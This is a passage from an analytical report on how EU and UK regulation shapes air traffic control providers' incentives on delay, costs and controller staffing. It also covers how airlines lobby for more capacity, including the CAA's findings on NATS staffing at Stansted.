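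A provider can thus gain at most 4.4% of its determined costs from extra traffic, over twice the highest bonus for low delay. If traffic is 1% above forecast, the imaginary provider earns an extra €500,000, as much as its full delay bonus. That 1% is about 1,600 crossings by the airliner described above. If the controllers already on duty can handle those flights, nearly all of the revenue is profit.

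The European Commission says the mechanism is meant to encourage providers to supply their services. A provider earns more when it handles more flights, up to a point, which seems at first to reward a higher declared capacity more strongly than the delay bonus does.

But most traffic does not depend on declared capacity. Airlines decide how many flights to operate for reasons such as fares, holidays and the state of the economy, and they still pay the charge for a flight that is delayed on the ground. Declared capacity affects revenue mainly through the flights that airlines would otherwise send around the congested airspace. The rest of the provider's gain or loss is the same whatever capacity it declares. Article 27 is therefore probably a much weaker incentive to declare more capacity than 4.4% suggests. Once traffic is more than 10% above forecast, further flights bring the provider more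 work but no more money.

A low traffic forecast would make such gains easier to obtain. The rules guard against this by making EUROCONTROL's base forecast the standard. An authority that wants to use a different forecast must consult airlines and the provider, give its reasons and attribute any difference to local factors.

### Cost risk sharing

Under Article 28, a provider that spends less than its determined costs over the reference period keeps the difference, and one that spends more bears the excess. Exceptions apply to investments and to unforeseeable changes in pensions, interest rates and taxes. A provider that cancels or postpones an investment normally has to return the savings to airlines. If investments cost up to 5% more than planned, the state may let the provider recover the excess, particularly where it needed more capacity.

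Ordinary staff costs have no such exception. A provider that hires more controllers than its plan allowed for pays for them itself until the next reference period, while one that leaves posts empty keeps the money. Suppose a controller costs €150,000 a year. Ten vacancies would then save the imaginary provider €1.5 million a year. Its maximum delay penalty is €500,000, and even if the vacancies increased delay enough to move it from the full bonus to the full penalty, it would lose only €1 million.

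This comparison is somewhat unfair to providers. Many vacancies reflect a shortage of trained people, and overtime for the remaining staff may offset some of the saving. But the financial incentives do not favour spare capacity.

### What providers were paid and charged

The Performance Review Body's 2018 monitoring report makes it possible to compare the three mechanisms for two years. The amounts are for en-route services across the Single European Sky, in millions of euros at 2009 prices.

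| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic risk sharing | +155 | +166 |
| Cost sharing | +167 | +70 |
| Delay bonuses and penalties | about +5 | −4 |
| Total gain to providers | about 327 | 232 |

The two approximate figures follow from the report's statement that the total fell by 29% between the years. They imply that in 2017 providers as a group received slightly more in bonuses than they paid in penalties, even though average delay was nearly double the target.

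Each provider's bonus or penalty depends on its own pivot, so many small bonuses can cancel out a few penalties, especially when the penalties stop growing soon after delay passes the pivot. In 2018, eight of more than 50 centres caused 69% of all delay, while many states met their targets or came very close.

In 2018 delay roughly doubled, and providers paid a penalty of €4 million. The Performance Review Body estimated that the year's delay cost airlines €1.7 billion. The penalty was therefore about 24 cents for every €100 of that cost, or about 20 cents per minute of delay. It was less than 0.1% of the providers' actual costs for the year, which were €6 billion. In the same year they gained €166 million because service units were 9.7% above forecast.

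The body concluded that monopoly providers, which do not bear most of the cost of the delays they cause, have only weak incentives to keep delay at the agreed level. Both years fell in RP2, under an older regulation, so they do not show how well the present formula works.

The same imbalance could arise under the current rules, however. In 2022 service units were 3.8% above plan, according to the Performance Review Body's *PRB Annual Monitoring Report*, while delay was more than three times the target. Under Article 27, a provider whose own traffic exceeded its forecast by 3.8% would have kept extra revenue equal to about 2.5% of its determined costs. If its maximum delay penalty was 2%, that revenue would have more than covered the full penalty.

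### The British scheme

The United Kingdom took part in the EU scheme until it left the Union. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), now sets its own price controls for NERL, the company within NATS that runs en-route control. NERL is part-privatised, so private shareholders bear part of its penalties.

The regulator has at times deliberately kept the financial incentives weak. In its RP3 conclusions, the CAA (2019) relaxed NERL's delay targets to match the Network Manager's plan and NERL's own schedule for introducing new systems. It also weakened the service incentives because it feared that the risk of high penalties would discourage NERL from carrying out its modernisation programme. It set the bonus on the main EU delay measure close to zero to avoid rewarding NERL for beating easier targets.

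New systems often reduce capacity while controllers learn to use them, so a heavy penalty for this year's delay gives a provider a reason to postpone work that would reduce delay later. Under the EU regulation, states should make sure that incentives do not harm planned investments in capacity, but the regulation does not specify how.

The current British price control covers 2023 to 2027. In its final decision, the CAA combined financial incentives on delay with what it calls reputational ones, where publicly missing a target is supposed to matter in itself. During the consultation, NERL (2023) had objected that the proposed targets were too strict and would make penalties inevitable. It said it would then focus on limiting the damage to its reputation, which would take controllers and managers away from training new controllers and preparing new technology.

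NERL's argument emphasised the harm to its reputation and the diversion of its staff. The company had an interest in easier targets, but if it was sincere, a penalty can influence a provider's decisions far more than its cash value would suggest. That influence may also be unwelcome, since a centre that takes instructors off training to reduce this summer's delay will have fewer controllers in a few years.

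NERL (2026) reports that average delay has fallen from two minutes per flight to around ten seconds in the 25 years since privatisation, with nearly 25% more flights and operating costs over 30% lower in real terms. The company, which was arguing against large changes to the framework, partly credits regulation and incentives. The figures cannot separate the effect of the incentives from those of new centres, new technology or private management, but they do show that low delay and financial incentives can coexist for a long time.

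The CAA's *CAP 3234* (2026) sets out its approach to the next price control, which starts in 2028. Airlines want effective incentives, but in their *NR28 Draft Method Statement Airline Community Response* (2026) they accept that the regulator must weigh these against NERL's ability to finance itself. This limits how strong any regulator can make the incentives, because a provider in financial trouble cannot simply close, and someone must still pay for its controllers.

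### Whether the sums are large enough to change behaviour

Penalties probably don't give the providers that cause most of Europe's delay a reason to improve, because these providers are often so far above their pivots that an achievable improvement would not reduce the penalty. If every provider had paid 2% of its costs in 2018, the total would have been about €120 million, or 7% of what the delay cost airlines. In 2024, the Performance Review Body advised states to include strong incentives in their plans for RP4 (European Commission, *Single European Sky annual monitoring highlights persistent capacity shortages*, 2024), so it evidently still saw room for improvement.

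When a provider's average delay is close to its pivot value, a few thousand minutes can determine whether it receives a bonus or a penalty, and its managers can see during the year which way the average is heading. Publicity may add to the pressure, because monitoring reports show a missed target whatever the size of the penalty.

Such a provider's response depends on what each remedy costs. On the figures assumed above, a full penalty of €500,000 would pay for about three controllers for a year, and new recruits would take about two years to train. The penalty is too small to justify much hiring, but it could easily justify measures that cost almost nothing, such as a better roster, a closer look at whether a regulation is necessary, or a higher declared capacity. The scheme should encourage some of these measures. A modest incentive can therefore influence the capacity a provider declares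 without producing new capacity.

Raising the penalties would not by itself solve this. If the maximum were ten times higher, hiring controllers in advance would become worthwhile for many more providers. But the reward for declaring two more flights an hour would also be ten times higher, because the formula does not distinguish between ways of reducing delay.

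## Cost targets and the supply of controllers

A provider that wants to reduce delay by hiring controllers must also meet a cost target. The EU requires the average cost of en-route control per unit of traffic to fall by 1.2% a year throughout RP4.

### The determined unit cost

The measure is the determined unit cost, which is a year's determined costs, with inflation removed, divided by the forecast number of service units. The imaginary provider, with costs of €50 million, has a determined unit cost of €50. The European Commission calculated a Union-wide figure of €55.07 for 2024, in 2022 prices, from costs of €7.1 billion and about 129 million service units.

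The unit rate that airlines pay also includes inflation and adjustments from earlier years. The Performance Review Commission reports that the average rate across Europe for 2025 was €65.28, while planned unit costs were €55.99. More than half of the difference came from revenue that providers had lost in 2020 and 2021 and were recovering. Airlines can therefore pay more per service unit even when the unit cost is falling.

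Total spending can rise even as the unit cost falls. Five annual cuts of 1.2% would bring the Union-wide unit cost to about €51.84, but the European Commission expects service units to grow by 14.4% over the same years, so total costs could rise by about 7.7% in real terms. The Commission considered an increase necessary to pay for faster recruitment and training and for new technology. It kept the increase below traffic growth because it expected economies of scale and because the Performance Review Body had found inefficiencies that providers could remove.

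At those growth rates, the imaginary provider's costs could rise by about €750,000 a year. That would pay for five more controllers each year at €150,000 each, if nothing else became more expensive. With no traffic growth, the provider would have to cut €600,000 in the first year, the cost of four controllers.

### From a cost ceiling to the number of open sectors

Keeping a sector open takes many more people than the two who work it at any moment. Suppose a controller spends 1,000 hours a year at a working position, after leave, breaks and training. A sector open 16 hours a day needs 2 × 16 × 365 = 11,680 controller hours a year, or about 12 controllers. Employing them would cost the imaginary provider €1.8 million a year and raise its unit cost by 3.6%, as much as the target requires it to save in three years.

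A provider also has to pay trainee controllers well before they can handle traffic alone. CANSO, the providers' trade association, says in its statement *Airspace capacity needs better EU regulation* (2024) that training takes two to three years on average. A student who starts in 2027 may not work alone until 2029 or 2030, so the costs fall in RP4 and most of the benefit in RP5. Experienced controllers also have to spend time instructing, and some students fail.

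The Dutch plan for RP4 shows how much training a provider may need just to maintain its number of controllers. *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/865* (2026) reports that LVNL plans to take on 27 students a year and hopes that more than 75% will qualify. Training will cost €88.1 million over the five years, including student salaries and better simulators. Yet because so many controllers will retire, LVNL expects its en-route staff to grow only from 82 to 85 full-time equivalents. At Maastricht, where a third of controllers are approaching retirement, the planned increase is from 296 to 306.

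ETF's *For a safe, sustainable, affordable and performant European sky* (2025) proposes treating training as an investment and spreading its cost over the years a controller is likely to stay. If training costs €300,000 and the controller stays for 30 years, the annual charge would be €10,000 plus the cost of financing. This would make early recruitment look less expensive under the unit cost target, although the provider would still have to pay for the training upfront.

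ETF, which represents many controllers, acknowledges that doubling their number less than doubles capacity. A provider in crowded airspace may therefore need to increase its staff faster than its traffic grows, but the cost target assumes costs will grow more slowly than traffic.

When a centre lacks the staff to split a busy sector, it can delay flights or let the team on duty handle more of them. Better tools or simpler routes may reduce the need to do either, but they take time and money. The Performance Review Commission reports that, across 31 providers, flight hours rose by 21.8% while controllers' hours on duty rose by 2.6%. Its text gives the period as 2008 to 2023, but its chart starts in 2012. The average number of aircraft in the air per controller on duty, calculated as flight hours divided by controller hours, rose by 19%.

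The commission counts this as a gain in productivity, which may be fair. The average number of flights per controller hour can rise without any increase in the peak load, because controllers have better equipment or because quiet hours have become busier. But controllers handled most of the extra traffic by taking more flights per hour, and very little of it through more hours of work.

### What delay costs compared with what the targets save

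The Performance Review Commission says that the €2.8 billion cost of delay in 2024 far exceeded the savings from pressure to reduce unit costs. Delay cost airlines about 30% as much as the en-route service did.

A rough calculation with the RP4 targets supports this. If the Union-wide unit cost stayed at €55.07 instead of falling by 1.2% a year, airlines would pay about €1.4 billion more over the five years. Air traffic control capacity and staffing officially accounted for 51.8% of delay in 2024, or about €1.45 billion. The delay figures cover a larger area and use different prices, but these differences are small compared with the roughly fivefold gap between the two annual amounts. Looser targets would not remove all of that delay, but the savings would cover the higher charges if they removed about a fifth of it.

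The commission therefore wants regulators to consider total economic cost, which combines the cost of the service with the cost of delay. The table illustrates this for the imaginary provider with 250,000 flights a year, assuming that each controller costs €150,000 and each minute of delay costs €125. The delay figures are invented and assume that each group of recruits reduces delay by less than the group before.

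| Extra controllers | Provider's costs | Unit cost | Delay per flight | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50.0m | €50 | 1.00 min | €31.3m | €81.3m |
| 20 | €53.0m | €53 | 0.50 min | €15.6m | €68.6m |
| 40 | €56.0m | €56 | 0.30 min | €9.4m | €65.4m |
| 60 | €59.0m | €59 | 0.24 min | €7.5m | €66.5m |

Total cost is lowest with 40 extra controllers, even though the unit cost is 12% higher than at the start. The last 20 controllers cost more than the delay they prevent. At these prices, a controller is worth hiring if the extra capacity prevents at least 1,200 minutes of delay a year. In the earlier example, a single morning's regulation caused over 2,000 minutes of delay.

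But this total, like the economic optimum behind the delay target, does not account for safety. If the imaginary provider hired nobody and raised its declared capacities until delay fell to 0.30 minutes, its total cost would be €59.4 million, lower than in any row of the table. A regulator that adopted total cost would still need another way to prevent providers from declaring unsafe capacities.

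Providers have not planned enough capacity to meet the delay targets. The commission found that their plans fell short of the required level of service in all ten editions of the Network Operations Plan approved since 2014. Providers often delivered less than they had planned, and they faced few consequences for either shortfall.

### The dispute over the RP4 plans

The European Commission applies three tests to a state's cost targets. It compares the change in unit cost over RP4 with the Union-wide trend of −1.2% a year, and the change over RP3 and RP4 together with a trend of −1.0%. It also compares the starting level with the average for similar providers. A state may deviate from the trends if the extra cost comes only from measures needed to meet its delay targets or from qualifying restructuring.

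The European Commission (2025) accepted Austria's targets in May 2025 and Portugal's on the same day. It rejected the first cost targets of several other states, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, and in March 2026 it opened a detailed examination of the revised Dutch targets.

| | Netherlands, revised plan | Switzerland, first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost in 2024 | €101.95 | €124.13 |
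| Proposed unit cost in 2029 | €103.73 | €128.79 |
| Annual change over RP4 | +0.3% | +0.7% |
| Annual change over RP3 and RP4 | +2.2% | +1.8% |
| 2024 level compared with similar providers | 9.0% higher | 41.8% higher |

The Dutch government argued that LVNL has to staff for the waves of arrivals and departures at Amsterdam Schiphol. Peak-hour traffic had returned to its pre-pandemic level, but total traffic had not. A provider in this position needs as many controllers as before but has fewer service units to spread their cost over. The government put the extra cost of peak capacity at about €40 million a year, a figure the Performance Review Board could not verify.

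The government also listed capacity measures worth €159.9 million over RP4. Its planned costs exceeded the RP4 trend by €77.1 million, about half the value of these measures, but exceeded the longer trend by €370 million, more than twice their value. The European Commission concluded that capacity measures could not explain the whole excess. Most of the increase had occurred before RP4 began, with the Dutch unit cost rising by 19% between 2019 and 2024. The new controllers therefore accounted for only part of the excess, but a state under pressure to reduce its total costs may still find training one of the easier things to cut.

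The Swiss provider Skyguide planned to increase the number of working controllers at Geneva and Zurich by about 10%. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1039* (2025), the European Commission found that the cost of this and other capacity measures was well below the excess, and questioned whether some of the measures were simply normal operations.

In the same decision, the European Commission expressed strong doubts that the joint plan of Switzerland, France, Germany and their neighbours would achieve its delay targets. It singled out Germany's capacity measures, not Skyguide's, as insufficient. It suggested training and recruiting more controllers, and asked for the maximum delay penalty to rise from 0.5% of determined costs to at least 1%. Switzerland therefore had to propose lower costs while its group considered more recruitment and its provider faced a larger penalty for delay.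 These requests are compatible if a provider can save money elsewhere, as the Commission believes. But a provider that cannot find the savings has a stronger reason to have its existing controllers handle more flights.

The revised Swiss plan also went to a detailed examination. Skyguide (2026) expected a decision in the summer of 2026 and said the charges in its plan would apply until then. Slovakia's revised cost targets led to another examination.

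In IFISA's *RP4 Performance Plan Assessment*, six staff organisations, including ATCEUC, ETF and IFATCA, jointly warn that the way the European Commission applies the cost targets could prevent several states from adding capacity just as demand is rising sharply. CANSO largely agrees, although its members employ the controllers. It calls the targets a "false economy" because total costs have barely changed in two decades while traffic has grown. CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* (2025) asks for more realistic targets that would let providers keep investing.

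Both groups would benefit from looser targets. The European Commission has to consider that a monopoly provider can describe almost any expense as necessary for capacity, and that airlines cannot switch to a cheaper provider. If the Commission accepted every such claim, the cost target would have little effect. But it tests costs by comparing them with trends and averages, which cannot directly show how many controllers a centre needs.

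### Whether cost targets caused the shortage

ETF calls the regulatory framework the primary cause of Europe's lack of capacity. The timing partly supports this. Providers took on notably fewer trainees between 2010 and 2016, and delay began to rise in 2014. The Performance Review Commission thinks the most likely reasons for the drop in trainees are cost-cutting after traffic fell in 2009 and the start of the EU performance scheme in 2012. But the drop began two years before the scheme, so the targets can at most have prolonged or deepened it.

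Providers in the scheme also invested 20% to 28% less than their approved plans in each year from 2012 to 2016, even though airlines were already paying for the projects through their charges. Investment caught up with the plans only in 2018. In 2023, the scheme's area had 5% fewer controllers than planned. A tight ceiling cannot explain unfilled posts that a provider's plan already funds.

Part of the explanation may be that Article 28 lets providers profit from vacancies, however generous the original budget. Raising the cost target, as CANSO proposes, would not change this. The EU could instead require providers to return money for controllers they did not hire, as they normally must for cancelled investments. That might be unfair to providers if they could not find suitable candidates, and CANSO reports that low numbers of applicants are a serious problem.

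The pandemic made the shortage of controllers worse, although it cannot explain the delays of 2018. By 2021, providers had lost a cumulative €11 billion in revenue compared with 2019 levels, according to EUROCONTROL's *Retrospective on the ANS industry’s response to the COVID-19 crisis*. Some of the cuts they made in response later limited their ability to restore capacity. The European Commission notes that the training cuts affected even centres that had long been short of controllers. Social distancing also made training difficult, and senior controllers left.

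Planning errors also contributed. Providers could not have foreseen in 2019 that the war in Ukraine would send so much traffic through south-eastern Europe, and forecasts remain unreliable. In March 2025, the Network Manager expected 2.54 minutes of delay per flight that year, double its estimate of a year earlier, but the actual delay was 1.7 minutes.

Differences between centres also suggest that the delays had more than one cause. The five centres that produced nearly half of the delay in 2024 handled only 10.6% of flight hours, and most centres avoided such severe delays under the same rules. Cost regulation probably encouraged providers to operate with little spare staff, while local recruitment, traffic and management determined which of them ran short of staff. The evidence supports calling the targets a contributing cause, but not the "primary cause", as ETF does.

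Recent improvements are just as hard to attribute. In the summer of 2025, delay per flight fell by 31% while traffic grew by 3%. CANSO credits investment in airspace design, technology and controllers. For 2025 as a whole, EUROCONTROL also points to better coordination and much less disruption from weather. Recruitment may have helped, since students who started when traffic recovered in 2022 would have qualified in 2024 or 2025. Orban (2026) reports in *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* that delay at Maastricht more than halved in the summer of 2026 with traffic broadly unchanged. The centre still plans to recruit more than 100 students over the coming years, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025*.

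## What airlines ask for and the means they have

Airlines pay for a provider's controllers and bear the delays when it has too few. In public, they ask for more controllers on better rosters, enough staff to open more sectors at busy times, and lower charges. They hardly ever ask openly for higher declared capacities, which would give the same team more aircraft to handle.

### More controllers and more open sectors

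Ryanair, Europe's biggest budget airline, wants the EU to make providers fully staff the first wave of morning flights and to fine those that don't. It repeated the demand in a July 2026 letter to the European Commission's president, according to Hotel and Restaurant Times' *Ryanair calls on “useless” von der Leyen to take action* (2026). An aircraft makes several trips a day, so a late first departure often delays the rest.

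Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, calls many of the restrictions that providers attribute to capacity "mythical". "They're ATC staff shortages", he says in Calder's *Ryanair boss warns of air traffic control delays and rowdy passengers*. The way providers record delay partly supports him. IATA, the airlines' global trade association, notes in *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026) that providers normally use the "staffing" code for short-term absences such as sickness. A long-term shortage that prevents a centre from opening enough sectors may appear as "capacity".

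Full staffing would therefore often mean more open sectors, although airlines seldom put it that way. The Network Manager was more explicit in a briefing about July 2025, listing sector opening schemes, and the staff to carry them out, among its priorities for summer 2026 (EUROCONTROL, 2025).

Airlines have made similar complaints for years. In 2017, the chief executives of Airlines for Europe (A4E), which represents large carriers such as Lufthansa Group and Air France-KLM, wrote jointly to providers. Aviation24.be (2017) reported that they complained of more than two million minutes of delay that July, 35% more than two years earlier. In 2019, IATA blamed "inadequate staffing, inflexible rostering" and asked providers to reform work practices so that staff could be deployed where needed.

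Corry's *PAPER flight-strips and outdated radio, Ryanair calls (again) on French government* (2026) reports that Ryanair has also called on France to recruit controllers without a cap and shorten their training. The French Senate's report *Performance du contrôle aérien* (June 2026) gives these demands some support. French controllers train for about five years, compared with three elsewhere in Europe, partly because they all qualify for en-route, approach and tower work. They also work in fixed teams, which makes it harder to match staffing to traffic. In 2024 they averaged 0.81 flights per controller hour, compared with a European average of 0.98.

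### Lower charges

Airlines often demand less delay and lower costs in the same statement. IATA complained in *Weak Targets, No Ambition* (March 2019) that delay was almost four times the EU target. It also cited an estimate that providers could cut their costs by up to 30%, and criticised the European Commission for removing cost pressure. O'Leary complained of "ridiculously expensive fees" in The Independent's *Air traffic control delays will be ‘worse than last summer’* (2025).

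These demands are compatible if providers waste money or fail to deliver what airlines have already paid for. IATA argues that providers do both. In 2019, it complained that over a quarter of the investment airlines had funded since 2012 remained unspent. In its 2026 report, it asks providers to deliver the staffing and investment agreed during consultations on charges.

The Senate's rapporteur, Vincent Capo-Canellas, recommends hiring about 60 more controllers a year from 2027 and paying for them from airline charges. At the €150,000 per controller assumed earlier, five years of extra recruitment would eventually add €45 million a year to costs, about 2% of the €2.2 billion that French charges raised in 2025. Delays caused by the French provider, DSNA, cost airlines €800 million that year. Leaving aside the cost of training, the extra controllers would pay for themselves if they cut that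 cost by about 6%. But 30% of French controllers will retire between 2029 and 2035, so many recruits would only replace people who leave.

### Higher declared capacities

IATA openly asks for higher declared capacities at airports, where they limit how many flights airlines may schedule. In December 2024, it called for rules that would require airports to review their declarations regularly and increase capacity where possible, with consequences for failing to deliver what they had declared (IATA, 2024). In its main statements on air traffic control, IATA does not ask for higher declared capacities in individual sectors.

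EUROCONTROL has made the clearest public calls to raise sector capacities. After summer 2025, it recommended that providers raise them and recruit more controllers, according to Airline Economics' *European air traffic grew 3.3% in summer 2025, with fewer delays* (2025). Raising capacities can be safe if better tools or simpler routes reduce the work each flight requires of controllers.

Airlines come closest to asking for more flights per controller when they criticise productivity. IATA points out in its report that controllers at every French and German en-route centre handled fewer flight hours per hour on duty than before. A provider could reverse this by scheduling fewer controllers in quiet periods or by giving each team more aircraft at the peak, but IATA does not say which it wants.

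Airlines may press for higher capacity figures in private, for example in the Network Manager's daily planning conferences. But the public record suggests that they mostly press for less delay at a lower price, and the provider decides how to achieve it.

### What IATA's delay figures measure

In December 2025, IATA (2025) reported that ATFM delay in Europe rose 114% between 2015 and 2024, while flights increased 6.7%. It estimated the cost of provider-caused delay from 2015 to October 2025 at €16.1 billion, and raised the estimate two months later. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* gives the details of the December announcement.

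| | First edition | February 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015 to October 2025 | 2015 to 2025 |
| Provider-caused delay | 111.5 million minutes | 112.4 million minutes |
| Cost to airlines | €9.7 billion | €10.9 billion |
| Value of passengers' lost time | €6.4 billion | €6.6 billion |
| Total | €16.1 billion | €17.5 billion |
| Prices | 2024 | 2025 |

Additional delay explains little of the increase between the editions, because the number of minutes rose by less than 1%.

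To estimate the cost, IATA took EUROCONTROL's delay data and kept only delays from causes it considers within a provider's control: capacity, routing, staffing, equipment, airspace management, special events and controllers' strikes. It then applied University of Westminster estimates of the cost of delays of different lengths to different aircraft, weighted by the mix of aircraft in Europe. It also added the value of passengers' time, at €22.34 an hour for personal travel and €54.56 for business.

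The total excludes weather delay, flights cancelled because of strikes, and the extra time airlines build into schedules because they expect delay. It comes to about €156 per minute, or €97 without passengers' time. The 2% of delayed flights that waited more than an hour produced 27% of the cost.

The 114% increase covers delay from all causes, including constraints at destination airports, according to a footnote in IATA's report, although IATA's press release says that the analysis excluded weather. The broader scope does not exaggerate the trend. By the report's percentages, delay within providers' control rose by roughly 130%, from about 6.5 million minutes in 2015 to 15.1 million in 2024.

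The choice of final year matters more, because delay peaked in 2024 and fell in 2025. Delay in 2025 was 82.7% higher than in 2015, while the number of flights was 11.5% higher.

Delay rises steeply once traffic exceeds capacity. In the earlier example of a sector with a declared capacity of 28 flights an hour, increasing planned traffic by 14%, from 29 to 33 flights, would more than quadruple the delay. IATA concludes that the problem is mainly structural because delay has grown so much faster than traffic, but comparing 114% growth in delay with 6.7% growth in traffic makes providers' performance look worse than it was. Providers are still responsible, because they should add capacity as traffic grows.

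IATA's strongest evidence is the difference between providers. France and Germany produced more than half of the provider-caused delay. DSNA controlled 14% of flight hours but accounted for 38% of the cost. IATA accepts that some delay is reasonable because a large surplus of capacity would cost too much.

### Public campaigns

A4E now concentrates on strikes. In its *Airline CEO declaration for a competitive and connected European Aviation Strategy* (March 2026), A4E called for compulsory arbitration before unions can call a strike, 21 days' notice of industrial action, protection for flights that cross a country during a strike, and a "right of redress" for airlines. The declaration's section on air traffic control does not mention recruitment or sector capacities.

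The European Regions Airline Association (ERA) represents airlines on thinner routes, where small disruptions can be expensive. *EU adopts Network Performance Plan 2025–2029* (ERA, 2025) reports that ERA members' delays had fallen by only 3% since January 2025. ERA wants ambitious targets and warns that smaller communities could otherwise lose air links. Under the Network Performance Plan, the Network Manager is expected to reduce delay by up to 30% and save more than 25 million minutes over RP4.

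Ryanair ranks air traffic control providers in a "league of delays". Travel Weekly reported in 2025 that France came first, followed by Spain, Germany, Portugal and the UK. The airline's home page shows a daily count of flights it says air traffic control has delayed. Another page offers passengers a template email to their transport minister, according to ITTN's *Ryanair Makes Fresh Appeal to European Commission Following Weekend ATC Delays*.

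The league measures delays to Ryanair's own flights, so it partly reflects where Ryanair flies. Over the first nine months of 2025, the airline counted 34,000 delayed flights in Spain and 16,000 in Germany. But in IATA's figures for 2015–2025, Germany's provider caused about twice as much delay as Spain's. In January 2026, Kathryn Leahy, chief operating officer of NATS, responded to O'Leary's criticism by saying that NATS had handled almost 24% of European flights in 2025 and caused 1.3% of the delay.

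A provider with low average delay can still face criticism after a failure. Corry (2026) reports in *Ryanair blames air traffic control failures for September cancellations* that NATS chief executive Martin Rolfe faced calls to resign after connectivity problems and a software fault in September 2026. Ryanair cancelled more than 1,000 flights that month, some because of strikes in Belgium.

In its annual report for 2025, DSNA acknowledged that a lack of capacity had caused very long delays, and described very strong pressure from the media and the courts. Public criticism can therefore matter to a provider even when its delay penalty has reached the maximum.

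### Consultation and network planning

Airlines also have formal ways to influence providers. National authorities must consult them on performance plans, including delay targets and incentives, and on costs and charges. Consultation gives airlines a record of the staffing and investment a provider has promised, but it does not give them a veto.

The European Commission also consults airlines. In April 2026, it held a workshop on varying air navigation charges, with room for 100 participants and a closed final session for states and their supervisory authorities (European Commission's *Invitation to the stakeholder consultation workshop* (2026)). In May, the transport commissioner discussed the performance and charging scheme with aviation organisations.

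Airlines also help plan each summer's traffic. A Ryanair flight operations manager sat on the panel at a EUROCONTROL event in May 2026. EUROCONTROL (2026) forecast 3.27 minutes of delay per flight from May to October. Its priorities were for providers to deliver "agreed capacities" and for airlines to plan realistic schedules and follow their flight plans. An agreed capacity helps airlines plan, but it may also make it harder for a centre to declare a lower one when controllers struggle.

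Lobbying has had limited success so far. In 2025, a European Commission spokesperson told Airline Economics that the Commission would consider protecting overflights when it revised the rules on air services. Any change would need support from member states, including some with the most strikes.

### The complaints about NATS staffing

NATS's en-route company, NERL, also guides arriving flights towards the London airports. Ryanair and Stansted Airport have twice complained to the CAA about this approach service in the airspace over Essex that serves Stansted and Luton.

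The first complaints followed delays in 2016. The CAA's preliminary view was that the delays occurred because NERL had cut staff significantly without reducing the number of controllers it needed. In 2017 the CAA found no breach of NERL's licence, but called the decision "finely balanced" and required improvements.

Ryanair complained again in September 2018. It said that the illness of one controller had closed the Essex airspace for nearly three hours. Stansted followed in January 2019. The CAA's *Investigation under s.34 of the Transport Act 2000* (2021) contains detailed figures on what had happened since the first case:

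| Year | Staffing delay at Stansted, minutes |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,041 |
| 2017 | 34 |
| 2018 | 124 |
| 2019 | 29,281 |

NERL attributed the fall after 2016 to controllers being more willing to work voluntary overtime, but the underlying shortage remained. Between June and September 2018, 10.7% of Stansted shifts had fewer controllers than NERL required, compared with 4.9% at Heathrow. Stansted shifts needed only two or three controllers, so one absence could have a large effect.

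The CAA found that NERL had breached its staffing duties between January 2019 and March 2020. NERL had carried out every item of its earlier action plan, but by then illness, early retirement and limits on training were foreseeable. NERL and Prospect, the controllers' union, argued that the CAA's price control had affected staffing. The CAA replied that NERL could have made different choices or challenged the settlement, and that its shareholders should bear any shortfall.

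The finding did not lead to a penalty. Ryanair had asked for NERL to reimburse costs by deducting a sum from airline charges. The pandemic had removed the excess demand, so the CAA made recommendations and took no formal enforcement action.

The CAA rejected the complaints that NERL had neglected airspace capacity, recorded delays misleadingly or favoured Heathrow. It found for NERL on capacity partly because NERL had raised the monitoring value for the Essex airspace. The value was 38 aircraft an hour until August 2018, while demand regularly reached 48. NERL raised it to 40, explaining that electronic flight strips, which replaced paper records of each flight, had reduced controllers' workload and improved their awareness of traffic. NERL considered further increases highly unlikely without new airspace design.

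The case shows how airline pressure can favour a higher monitoring value even when no airline asks for one. Ryanair had asked for less complex airspace and more capacity for Stansted, and the CAA treated the increase in the monitoring value as part of NERL's effort to provide that capacity. The increase may have been entirely justified, and there is no evidence that the complaints caused it.

### Stronger penalties and compensation

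Unlike the EU's delay penalty, Ryanair's proposed fine for understaffing would depend on staffing, so a provider could not avoid it by declaring a higher capacity with the same people. Much would depend on how "fully staffed" was defined. If the standard were the provider's own roster, the provider could plan fewer open sectors and meet it with fewer controllers.

IATA asked in 2019 for penalties on providers that fail to deliver agreed capacity targets, according to Corporate Travel Community's *IATA releases measures to facilitate airspace modernisation and reform in Europe* (2019). Under the EU scheme, a capacity target is a delay target, so a provider could avoid this penalty by any means that reduced delay. Compensation based on minutes of delay would have the same weakness, but it would go to the airlines that were delayed, whereas the present penalty slightly lowers everyone's charges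 two years later.

### The providers' reply

Providers say that airlines cause some of the congestion they complain about. *Why flight plan adherence matters* (Pring, 2025), written for the providers' association CANSO, reports that in June and July 2025 an average of 1,918 flights a day, about one in twenty, moved to an unplanned altitude and entered regulated airspace for reasons other than weather. Pilots may want a better altitude or route, but the change brings unexpected traffic into one sector and wastes capacity that another had reserved. The unexpected traffic can overload controllers, and a capacity manager may respond by accepting less traffic over the following days.

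EUROCONTROL estimates that following flight plans could reduce delay by 5% to 10%. Airlines share responsibility for deviations with controllers, who have to approve them and often do so to be helpful.

Airlines and providers also disagree about how useful timetables are for planning staffing. Ryanair says that providers know airlines' timetables almost a year ahead and should staff for them. NERL replied during the CAA's investigation that these timetables do not show which routes flights will take, and that airlines may finalise flight plans only an hour before departure. A provider can therefore use a published timetable to estimate how many controllers it will need, but not to work out exactly how many flights will enter each sector.

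NERL also complained that airports set runway schedules without considering airspace capacity. Stansted planned to increase its scheduled movements from 50 an hour to 53 and later 55, although the airspace above was already a bottleneck. When aircraft fall behind schedule, their later flights can arrive in bunches that exceed a sector's capacity. The CAA accepted that poor punctuality, which was mostly not NERL's fault, had contributed to the capacity delays of 2018. But it rejected NERL's claim that traffic growth had been unexpected, because traffic had only returned to its 2007 level.

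CANSO also asks airlines to review their turnaround times, the time they allow between an aircraft's arrival and its next departure. Longer turnarounds would absorb some delay before it spread to later flights. But each aircraft could then make fewer flights a day, so low-cost airlines have a strong interest in keeping turnarounds short.

### What each side would gain

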